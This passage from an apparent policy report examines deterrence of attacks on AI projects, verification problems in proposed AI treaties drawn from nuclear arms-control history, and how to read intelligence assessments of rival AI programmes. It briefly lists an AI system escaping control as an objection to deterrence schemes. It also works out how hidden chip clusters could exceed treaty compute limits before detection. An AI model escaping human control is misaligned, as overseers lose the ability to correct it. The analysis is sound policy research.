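Hendrycks and Khoja don't address these details. They mention better missile defences, drones and cyberweapons, but rely mainly on the idea that a superintelligent research force would keep inventing things faster than rivals could cope. Fearon's point about factories and training partly answers this, but it gets weaker if AI also speeds up manufacturing.

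### Strategies to prevent attacks on AI projects

In his chapter, Mueller asks how a country could discourage attacks on its AI projects, whereas MAIM would use the threat of such attacks to restrain those projects. A country has three broad options for discouraging attacks.

- *Denial* means making an attack unlikely to succeed, by guarding, hiding or duplicating data centres. The country pays most of the cost in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever it left unprotected.
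- *Punishment* means threatening to retaliate. This may be cheaper for a country that already has strong armed forces, but the threat is hard to believe when the attack is small or anonymous.
- *Inducement* means making peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or being more open about AI projects. The rival has to believe that the benefits will last.

Mueller warns that these options can undermine each other. A government that leaves a data centre exposed to reassure a rival, as Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested, can't also protect it fully. Backup capacity and better ways to identify attackers interfere less with the other options, because neither threatens anyone. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. That would be difficult in the United States, where AI companies have a strong incentive to exaggerate when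 they seek investment.

Mazarr proposes a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society for AI-enabled attacks and accidents with stronger cybersecurity and better disaster recovery. Mazarr concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough. His strategy assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and he accepts that crossing one sharp threshold could change the situation completely.

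*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' new AI-enabled weapons. The idea is drawn from the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the race to AGI goes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Washington could start without an agreement with Beijing, which is an advantage over MAIM's more cooperative forms. But the strategy would leave the risk of losing control of American AI to other policies.

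The RAND strategists and Hendrycks disagree most directly about protecting data centres. Mazarr and Mueller think protection calms a rivalry by leaving an attacker less to gain, while Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive, heavily protected race would cause panic. Nuclear history offers support for both views. Protecting missiles and submarines made deterrence more stable, but missile defences alarmed rivals because they might let a country attack without fear of retaliation. Protecting a data centre is more like missile defence if the centre is about to produce a decisive weapon, and more like protecting submarines if no single project can bring dominance. The dispute is therefore largely about how suddenly AI will improve, which nuclear strategists have no special knowledge of.

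### Limits of nuclear expertise

Strategists also disagree about whether a faster race would be safer. In the collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long, uncertain period before AGI, when governments can easily misjudge one another. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, which included crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She would shorten the period before AGI, and hopes that AGI could then help leaders predict how a rival will react.

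Miles Brundage, a former policy lead at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that competition is already making companies less careful. Some used to hold models back for many months before release, but outside testers now typically get a few days or weeks to examine them. Kreps assumes that governments could track each other's progress through published tests and computing use, though she admits that a country that is open about its progress may lose out if its rival isn't. Her case is weaker than Brundage's because a race gives both countries more reason to hide their progress.

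The strategists' timelines also vary. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, and Mueller doesn't expect it before the 2030s. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Advice to move quickly but openly is much easier to follow if there are 15 years to agree on the rules instead of one year.

Nuclear training can mislead in other ways. Unlike warheads, AI systems might act without orders and can be copied over a network, so a spy could wipe out a country's lead without attacking anything. Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most advanced AI, and Mueller notes that Washington has only limited influence over them. The Cold War is also just one case. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that MAD lasted even though reality often strained its assumptions, so it is hard to know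 which of its conditions were essential.

AI researchers themselves made many of the objections to MAIM, though often with help from strategists. MIRI drew its seven-point checklist for deterrence partly from Mazarr's earlier work, and Wildeford and Delaney credit the RAND critique for some of their points.

| Objection | What AI researchers contributed | What strategists contributed |
|---|---|---|
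| No clear threshold | Why AI abilities are hard to predict and keep growing after training | The danger of starting a war on unclear evidence |
| Sabotage may only delay a project | How developers recover from a failed training run | How many targets an attacker would have to hit |
| Nuclear deterrence would survive | The suggestion that countries could protect their nuclear systems | Fearon's detailed account of why a disarming strike would probably fail |
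| MAIM rewards striking first | The problem of fast, hidden progress | The role of survivable forces in keeping the peace |
| An AI system may escape control | Most of the argument | Very little |

A team without a strategist could work through MIRI's checklist in a day and find most of the problems with thresholds and sabotage. It would more likely need a specialist to judge whether nuclear forces would survive, and whether a proposal would push governments to attack before they were sure.

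## Testing AI treaty proposals against arms-control experience

A treaty would restrain AI by consent, whereas MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage. Goldstein describes Anthropic urging its rivals towards AI arms control in 2026 in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose the idea outright in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, and Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of an agreement in June in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. Proposals range from brief calls for an "IAEA for AI", modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a full text meant to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

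Someone with arms-control experience would ask the same six questions about any of them.

1. *What would the treaty limit?* Inspectors can count missile silos, but they can't count "dangerous AI" until someone defines it by something measurable.
2. *Who observes it?* It could be the rival government, an international agency, or each country's own satellites and spies.
3. *What else does the observer learn?* A visit to check one weapon may reveal how to defeat another.
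4. *How soon would cheating show?* Detection helps only if the other side still has time to respond.
5. *Who decides that the checks suffice?* Engineers can estimate the chance of catching a cheat, but politicians have to accept it.
6. *What follows a breach?* An agency that finds a violation may have no power to do anything about it.

### The 1963 dispute over inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit some of the sites. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recounts that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year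 did not ban underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspectors.

A hypothetical example shows why better arithmetic wouldn't have settled the dispute. Suppose instruments record 50 ambiguous events in a year, 5 of which are secret tests. If inspectors choose sites at random and always recognise a test when they visit one, the chance that three inspections miss all five tests is 45/50 × 44/49 × 43/48, or 72 percent. Three inspections therefore have a 28 percent chance of finding at least one test, and seven have a 55 percent chance.

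Neither figure is obviously enough. A government that would suffer badly if caught might be deterred by a 28 percent chance of detection. A government that thinks a few secret tests could give its rival a decisive weapon might insist on a 90 percent chance, which would take 18 inspections. The number of inspections needed also depends on how many secret tests would matter. If there were only one, seven inspections would find it just 14 percent of the time. Better instruments could help more than extra inspections. If seismologists could rule out 30 of the earthquakes, three inspections would find a violation 60 percent of the time.

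Both sides of the test-ban debate also used technical uncertainty to support their positions. A country can muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but nobody knew how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the consequences of getting caught. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to argue that technical evidence narrows the choice but politicians decide how much risk to accept. An AI paper that calls its checks "sufficient" should therefore state the smallest violation they would catch, how likely and how quickly they would catch it, and who would have to agree that this is enough.

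### Why inspections give away secrets

Rivals could often save money by agreeing to limit their weapons, yet they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute this to a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage worth exploiting.

Their model has one state that might arm secretly and another that watches it. Leaving out the discount on later payoffs, a deal without inspections can hold if

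(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't succeeded yet. S is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is what the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 10, G = 30 and k = 0.5, the expected gain is 2.5, and the deal can hold with a chance of detection as low as 17 percent.

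If satellites and spies can't raise τ enough, inspectors might. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war, and once they learn enough, their government would do better to exploit that knowledge than to keep the deal. If that happens before τ is high enough, no deal will last, even though both countries would be better off with one.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections because it feared that Washington would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the United States reportedly did infiltrate the UN inspectorate. In the 1930s, Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how weak its forces were, since France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. The great powers did limit large warships, which their spies could watch being built.

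The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the most useful case for AI because its negotiators found a way to check compliance without exposing unrelated secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. The two sides later agreed on narrower checks. American engineers devised a sensor for a Soviet factory in Votkinsk that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Thirty American inspectors lived beside the factory for thirteen years, according to Leklem and Maheshwari in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*.

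Coe and Vaynman think that domestic quarrels over arms control mostly result from this trade-off. The Soviet side of the INF case doesn't fit that view very well. Soviet leaders dropped their objections largely because they decided that their generals had been exaggerating the danger, which was partly a political judgment. Vaynman's later book gives domestic politics a larger role. New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises the book's argument that uncertainty after a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible.

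### "IAEA for AI" and the dead zone

The IAEA checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and others have suggested it as a model for AI. Wasil (2024) explains in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the proposals vary but usually call for a body that sets safety standards, monitors compliance and spreads the benefits of AI. Some would have the body track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium.

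In a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe call such proposals "fundamentally flawed" for the large models that underlie most AI products. They judge a technology by how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how widely armies and companies use it. Inspectors must look more closely when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they see more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Nuclear inspections are intrusive, but nuclear technology has few uses, so an inspector at a power station learns little about a country's tanks or submarines. AI is widely used and its uses are hard to tell apart, a combination Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone" for arms control. The same software can plan deliveries or air raids, and checking its purpose might require access to algorithms, training data and plans for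 its use.

They propose an "AI cartel" instead, in which leading states and companies would agree to make military AI easier to recognise. Members might run it on separate hardware or build in technical watermarks that civilian systems lack. The precedent is rocketry, where the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways in the 1960s. By the 1970s the missiles were in remote underground silos and the space rockets stood above ground. The superpowers did this for military and engineering reasons, and easier monitoring was a side effect. The cartel would need governments to mark their military systems on purpose, and a government that wanted to hide a system would leave it unmarked.

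The dead-zone argument is weaker against a treaty that bans large training runs for every purpose, because inspectors wouldn't have to tell military AI from civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all mechanised vehicles, including tractors. Spies might have been able to verify such a ban, but it would have done enormous damage to the civilian economy. MIRI disagrees with Vaynman and Volpe about the danger of AI as well as about inspections. It accepts that kind of economic harm because it thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, whereas they assume that no country will gain a decisive lead, in which case governments have much less reason to open up to inspectors.

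An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would also be weak at enforcement. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't punish. It referred Iran's secret nuclear programme to the UN Security Council, which backed sanctions, and Iran eventually accepted a deal in 2015. The United States left the deal three years later. Wasil gives a worse example from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which in 2021 suspended some of Syria's rights for breaking the chemical weapons treaty. Russia supported Syria and blocked stronger action in the Security Council, where it has a veto. The United States and China have vetoes too, so anyone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" has to explain what would happen if either of them cheated.

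### MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI introduces its draft with a disclaimer: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international law." The draft, which would create an International Superintelligence Agency, still answers all six questions, so a specialist can find specific faults in it.

| Question | Typical "IAEA for AI" proposal | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What would it limit? | Unsafe development, by standards still to come | Training above 10²⁴ computing operations, further training of an existing model above 10²³, and some research |
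| Who observes? | International inspectors | The new agency, national intelligence services and whistleblowers |
| What else do they learn? | Possibly algorithms, data and military uses | Training code and data for declared runs, and the location of almost all AI chips |
| How soon does cheating show? | Depends on access | Continuously at declared sites, and within about a day of a vote to inspect a suspected one |
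| Who decides that checks suffice? | The agency and its members | The agency's staff, under a 15-member council that votes by majority |
| What follows a breach? | Usually a report to the Security Council | Sanctions, loss of chips, sabotage or military strikes |

A hidden cluster could break the draft treaty's training limits before countries next update their chip registers, which they would do only every 90 days. Countries would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site within 120 days. At their theoretical top speed, 16 of these chips would take two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴ operations, so small clusters pose little risk of training a banned model from scratch. But they could reach the lower limit for further training in about 73 days. A thousand hidden chips, worth roughly $31 million, could break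 the main limit in a month even at 40 percent of top speed. The treaty therefore depends on finding hidden clusters before they start work, by tracking chips from the factory and with help from informants and countries' own intelligence.

The draft would also require countries and developers to reveal a lot. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, a developer would have to submit all its training code in advance, let agency staff see the data under supervision, and hand over copies of the model on request. Training a new frontier model takes far more than 10²⁴ operations and would be illegal, so the agency would see few secrets from frontier training. But the agency would also monitor the data centres that run existing models, including any that do military work. MIRI would keep these checks narrow where possible and adapt them to how sensitive each site is for national security. If the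 agency couldn't verify how a country was using its chips, the country would have to switch them off.

No country would have a veto in the council, and a majority could order up to 20 surprise inspections a year in any member country. This would remove the obstacle that protected Syria, but it would also make the treaty much harder for the United States, China or Russia to sign, since each could be outvoted on access to its most sensitive sites. A country could leave only after giving a year's notice and surrendering or disabling its large chip clusters.

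An arms-control lawyer would probably worry most about the provisions on breaches. Any member with "credible evidence" of a banned project could attack it, even in a country that never signed, and the council would review the attack afterwards. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a non-member would have made no such promise, so the result is close to MAIM with a legal justification. MIRI cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, not to unfinished research. The draft also requires an attack to stop once "AIAI" confirms that the threat is over, but the agency it sets up has a different name, an error that a specialist reviewer would probably have caught quickly.

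### Visible training runs and chips that report on themselves

Researchers who work on AI verification reply that inspectors don't need to examine the model itself. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of power and coordination, so it is hard to hide and leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley accepts this and places large data centres, in ease of verification, somewhere between missile silos, which satellites can count, and fermenters, which can make either beer or germ weapons.

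Hardware could reduce the exposure further. A chip could keep a tamper-evident record of its work and produce a cryptographic proof that it had followed the rules, without revealing the code or data. MIRI would combine such records with simpler checks. Operators would declare what each cluster was doing, and the agency would rerun some of the declared work at its own site to see whether the results matched. It could also measure power and heat, or restrict the connections between chips to hinder training. Training a large model requires chips to exchange results constantly, while answering users' questions needs far less traffic.

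These methods could do for AI what the sensor did at Votkinsk, but they are at an early stage. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, and notes that this work doesn't show such methods would withstand a hostile government. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. More efficient algorithms let a permitted training run produce a more capable model, and some models improve by doing more computing when they answer a question, with no new training. MIRI would therefore ban research that makes AI more efficient. Research is much harder to check than chips, and the draft suggests interviewing researchers and monitoring where they work.

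Daley argues that even if each method works, the problems can make one another worse. A government that fears spying will restrict what inspectors see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the treaty in the other country can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. AI adds to the problem because the analysis that helps detect a hidden training run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking records. A series of routine reports might reveal how often a lab runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports until it had better tools to analyse them.

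Daley tests the argument on a modest agreement in which the United States and China declare large training runs in advance but can still carry them out. Even this agreement would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent. He does not measure how strong the cycle would be, and negotiators can sometimes break it, as they did with the INF Treaty, by designing a narrow check and accepting that it will miss some violations.

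He proposes similar remedies. The inspected side should be able to verify what inspectors collected and kept, and engineers from both countries should test the equipment together before negotiators take firm positions. An international Group of Scientific Experts did this kind of joint testing for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but it took two decades, and an AI version would have to work in much shorter cycles.

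### Treaty data

The Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database at Uppsala University in Sweden that covers arms-control agreements since 1817. Staff there code each agreement's terms, the weapons and facilities it covers, and the ways of checking compliance. In April 2026, more than 20 teams spent two days using the data to look for lessons for AI, according to the centre's *AMC Data*. Their findings are useful, but the teams worked quickly and made some mistakes.

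In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Tefera, Kumar and colleagues sorted 128 agreements into four levels: verified compliance, self-reporting, consultation only, and no oversight. Nearly 40 percent had no oversight. A heading in the article gives this as 40 percent of "all regulated weapons", but the two differ because one treaty may cover thousands of weapons and another only a few. They counted 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. They describe verified compliance as inspection by an independent body and give the US-Soviet SALT talks as an example, but the superpowers checked SALT I with their own satellites.

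Leklem and Maheshwari studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an international body 4.9 percent of the time. Agreements among many countries used international inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. These figures must be shares of mechanisms, because no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer gives 4.9 percent. A treaty with many mechanisms therefore counts many times. All ten promises not to interfere with the other side's satellites and similar monitoring tools were in two-country agreements. MIRI's draft treaty would extend that promise to every member.

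*Trust but Quantify* (Miars, Riley and colleagues, 2026) scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on how thoroughly they provide for verification. It gives the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access (2.0 each), followed by whether inspections start automatically and how much of a weapon's life cycle they cover (1.5 each). Inspectors' independence and provisions on satellites and similar tools count for less.

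| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 59 |
| New START | 57 |
| INF Treaty | 54 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 49 |
| Open Skies Treaty | 36 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored 14 points higher on average, but Miars and colleagues found many exceptions and thought politics explained them better than danger did. However, the Biological Weapons Convention scores above the Antarctic Treaty, even though it has no effective means of verification and the Antarctic Treaty lets observers visit any station at any time. An arms-control specialist would notice this at once, and it suggests that counting provisions is a poor way to measure how well they work.

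The broad pattern is probably more reliable than the scores. The most intrusive checks were mostly between two superpowers that could make equal demands on each other. The Iran deal had several parties, but its inspections covered only Iran. MIRI wants intrusive inspections in almost every country, which has little precedent in the data. Domestic politics can also lead a country to abandon a treaty it has signed. The United States signed the Arms Trade Treaty, never ratified it, and announced in 2019 that it would withdraw (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026).

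### Asking people who have done it

Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, want arms-control specialists and AI developers to work together before governments build AI deeply into their weapons programmes. All three work at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. In April 2026 the center brought together more than 100 experts from governments, universities and AI companies at Asilomar in California, including Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiations for New START.

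The organisers later released seven principles, including that humans must keep meaningful control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principles are more a starting point for talks than a draft treaty, because inspectors couldn't check most of them and "AI must protect human survival" doesn't define a violation. The group focuses on nuclear and biological dangers, so its members' experience may be less relevant to a treaty on superintelligence.

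Shaw and colleagues note that some AI companies have begun to hire people who understand security, but that the pool of qualified candidates is "shallow". An AI inspectorate would have trouble recruiting engineers from AI companies because of pay. Leklem and Maheshwari put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and OPCW at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

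Someone drafting an AI treaty may need only a few hours of a former negotiator's time. Maynard Glitman, the chief American negotiator of the INF Treaty, described its verification debate in his memoir as a choice between watching the Soviets and protecting American secrets. A person with that background can be asked whether the United States could accept each inspection clause if foreign inspectors used it at an American lab that does classified work, as well as at a Chinese one. The American proposal for "anytime, anywhere" inspections in the INF talks failed that test.

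## Using and understanding intelligence from outside government

Treaties on AI and proposals to deter rivals by threatening sabotage, such as MAIM, both depend on governments finding out what their rivals are building. Researchers outside government can't see most of what intelligence agencies collect, but they can learn how the agencies reach judgments and how to read the few they publish.

Several US agencies share the work of covering foreign AI. The CIA recruits human sources and writes analysis based on every kind of intelligence. The National Security Agency intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies satellite images. The Defense Intelligence Agency follows foreign armed forces, the State Department's small intelligence bureau writes for diplomats, and the Energy Department's intelligence office can call on scientists at the national laboratories.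 The FBI tries to catch foreign spies at American AI companies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence community, and its National Intelligence Council coordinates joint assessments.

### From a question to an assessment

Suppose a Commerce Department export-control official wants to know whether a Chinese lab could train a much larger model within a year. *The China Deep Dive* (2020), the House Intelligence Committee's review of the intelligence agencies' work on China, describes six phases that such a question would go through.

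1. *Planning.* Coordinators turn the question into specific needs, such as the number of advanced chips the lab can use, and rank it against other officials' requests.
2. *Collection.* Agencies look for new data centres in satellite images, intercept messages and question sources.
3. *Processing.* Staff translate, decrypt and sort what comes in.
4. *Analysis.* An analyst combines the material into a draft, which managers and other agencies challenge.
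5. *Dissemination.* The assessment goes to officials who have the right clearance and a need to know.
6. *Evaluation.* The official gives feedback, which may lead to a new question.

The Commerce official's question could easily fail at the planning stage. The committee found that Commerce and other domestic departments had not historically been among the agencies' main customers, and it wanted them to get more support. This matters for AI because Commerce runs the chip controls. The committee also found that compartmentation, which restricts each secret to a small group, made it harder for decision-makers to reach a common understanding of China's intentions. An official with a clearance may therefore have seen only part of the evidence.

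### Probability, confidence and dissent

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called Intelligence Community Directive 203, gives analysts two sets of words for seven ranges of probability.

| Probability | Term | Alternative term |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
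| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

The ranges are wider than many readers would guess, since an "unlikely" event can have a 45 percent chance of happening. Words such as "could" and "might" have no range. Vague wording can do harm. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, American military planners put the chance of success at around 30 percent, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had a "fair chance", which he took as encouragement.

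A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind a judgment, not the probability of the event. An analyst with a complete list of a lab's chips might have high confidence that a training run has a roughly even chance of success. Another who relies on one doubtful informant might call success likely but have low confidence in that judgment. To avoid confusion, Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. It doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, so it helps to look for a definition in the assessment itself. According to a National Intelligence University history of the practice, the need for a definition became clear after the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, which used confidence language without explaining it.

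Analysts don't always follow the directive. One practitioner who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalled in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news site, that only a tiny fraction used the directive's framework. Analysts often write "likely" without having a percentage in mind. This is one person's recollection, but it is a good reason not to enter "likely" into a model as 67 percent.

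Analysts must also tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) attributes only to the CIA the judgment that COVID-19 more likely came from a research-related incident than from nature, so it would be wrong to write that "US intelligence concluded" this. In January 2025 the CIA said it had low confidence in the judgment, but the assessment leaves this out.

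Declassified extracts need similar care, because officials choose what to release. One finding in the public version of the House committee's review reads "There is [redacted] familiarity and expertise on China issues". The missing text may be "insufficient", and the committee's recommendation to mentor a new generation of China analysts supports that reading, but readers outside government can't tell how serious the committee thought the problem was.

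### Reading the 2026 threat assessment on AI

ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (March 2026) is the latest public assessment to practise on. It has about a page on AI and describes China as the most capable competitor, one that "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030".

This is a claim about China's aim, not a forecast of whether China will succeed. "AI leader" could refer to the best models, the widest use or the most influence abroad, and ODNI doesn't define it. The next sentence is about adoption at scale, which fits the view that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through its economy. AGI and superintelligence don't come up, so the sentence isn't evidence that American intelligence agencies believe China is racing to build either.

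The sentence also has no probability word or confidence level. The report uses probability words elsewhere, for example when it says the Chinese army is "probably" making uneven progress on capabilities for seizing Taiwan. A year earlier, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. The agencies may have dropped those words because they are now more certain, or someone may just have shortened the sentence. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain such changes, but ODNI didn't explain this one. It also didn't cite a source for the 2030 goal, which resembles the one in China's public plan of 2017, so anyone who cites both the plan and the assessment may be counting the same evidence twice.

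The passage's statement that humans must keep control of machines is a view about policy, not intelligence about a foreign country. Many people in the AI safety community share that view, but the agencies offer no evidence there about how likely a loss of control is.

Omissions from intelligence assessments are hard to interpret. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the agencies discussed AI-generated disinformation and election interference in 2024 but barely mentioned them in 2026. The article also mentions the Trump administration's dismantling of efforts against misinformation. A topic can disappear from an assessment for political reasons while the threat continues. The 2026 assessment also concentrates on the next year, so omitting superintelligence doesn't show that the agencies dismiss it.

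Press reports can include claims that are missing from the official text. Director Tulsi Gabbard told senators about an AI-assisted extortion operation that Defense One describes as "China-run". Her prepared remarks, printed in ODNI's *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), attribute it only to "cyber actors". She may have departed from those remarks when she spoke, so a researcher should check the recording before attributing the operation to China.

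### What a service could see of a rival AI project

An intelligence service can learn much more about the physical side of an AI project than about the ideas behind it.

| Evidence | What it could reveal | What it could leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images of data centres | Location, size and pace of construction | Which models run there |
| Power lines, substations and generators | The most computing the site could do | Whether it trains models or serves customers |
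| Customs records and smuggling cases | How many advanced chips a lab might have | Whether the chips are in use |
| Job advertisements and publications | Which kinds of research are growing | Whether secrecy is military or commercial |
| Intercepted messages and informants | Plans, deadlines and test results | Whether the speaker is right, or is lying |

An analyst without access to a data center can estimate its computing capacity from its power draw. If a site draws 100 megawatts and each H100-class chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site could run roughly 70,000 chips. At 40 percent of their top speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about six weeks. However, power draw alone doesn't show whether the site is training a model or answering customers' questions.

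AI Frontiers published the fullest argument that MAIM has an observability problem. The commentary argues that outsiders can track chips, computing power and data centres fairly well, but that progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from less data. A government that watched only hardware could see chips stockpiled for a national cloud service and mistake them for a bid for superintelligence. It could also miss a better algorithm that needed no new facilities. The work may be spread across many labs and advance in sudden bursts, which would leave little time to react. Spying might fill some of the gaps, but it could also help the spying country catch up, so its rival might treat it as theft.

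The commentary's main example is DeepSeek's R1, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because the report on the underlying model was already public. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* reports that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. But some Pentagon employees had reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024. The agencies' own work on the company is mostly secret, so it is unclear whether analysts missed R1's importance or wrote a warning that officials didn't read, and these two failures need different remedies.

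A closed project would be harder to follow. An informant or a successful hack could reveal an algorithm, but the AI Frontiers commentary argues that Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate than Western ones. Encryption also makes interception less useful, as the House committee warned in 2020. A government's intentions are even harder to learn, because it may not have decided what to do with a powerful model until it has one.

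### How often a warning would be false

Imperfect warning signs are a particular problem when dangerous projects are rare. Suppose that 5 percent of suspect AI projects are dangerous, and that a warning sign, such as a sudden halt in publishing, appears in 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the others. Among 1,000 suspect projects, the results would be as follows.

| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
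|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 projects with the sign, or about 30 percent, are dangerous. A government that sabotaged all 135 would attack 95 harmless projects and still miss ten dangerous ones.

Under Directive 203, a 30 percent chance is "unlikely". An official who saw only that word might relax, even if the risk had just risen from 5 percent. An analyst would do better to give the number and say how much it had changed.

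Reducing false alarms helps more than catching every dangerous project. If the sign appeared in only 2 percent of harmless projects instead of 10 percent, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous would rise from 30 to 68 percent. If the sign appeared in every dangerous project but still in 10 percent of harmless ones, the chance would rise only to 34 percent. If a project also showed a second, independent sign with the original error rates, the chance would rise to 77 percent. New chips and new power lines are not independent signs, because any large data centre needs both.

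The initial 5 percent is the least certain number, since there is no record of past superintelligence projects to calculate it from. If the true share were 1 percent, the same warning would mean only a 7 percent chance of danger. Anyone who proposes acting on warning signs should therefore show how the advice changes with the initial figure.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

At the start of the missile age, American intelligence greatly overestimated how many missiles a rival would build. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The following year, American analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged American fears by boasting about mass production, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that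 the United States was falling behind.

The analysts had little direct evidence of deployed missiles, so they relied heavily on what Soviet factories could produce. American U-2 spy planes found few signs of missile bases but had photographed only part of the Soviet Union. The Air Force argued that more missiles were hidden, while the Army and Navy gave much lower estimates. Each service had a stake in the estimate, because a large Soviet force would justify more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force operated.

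Satellite photographs largely settled the matter. The first successful American spy satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, though the Air Force still estimated about 50. The real number seems to have been about four, well below the American total.

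Someone who estimates Chinese AI from the number of chips China could make or smuggle risks repeating the error of treating capacity as a finished programme. The error may be harder to correct this time. Satellites could find missiles because the missiles were large and kept at fixed sites. Satellite images could likewise correct an exaggerated count of data centres, but not an exaggerated belief about a rival's algorithms.

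### How accurate analysts are

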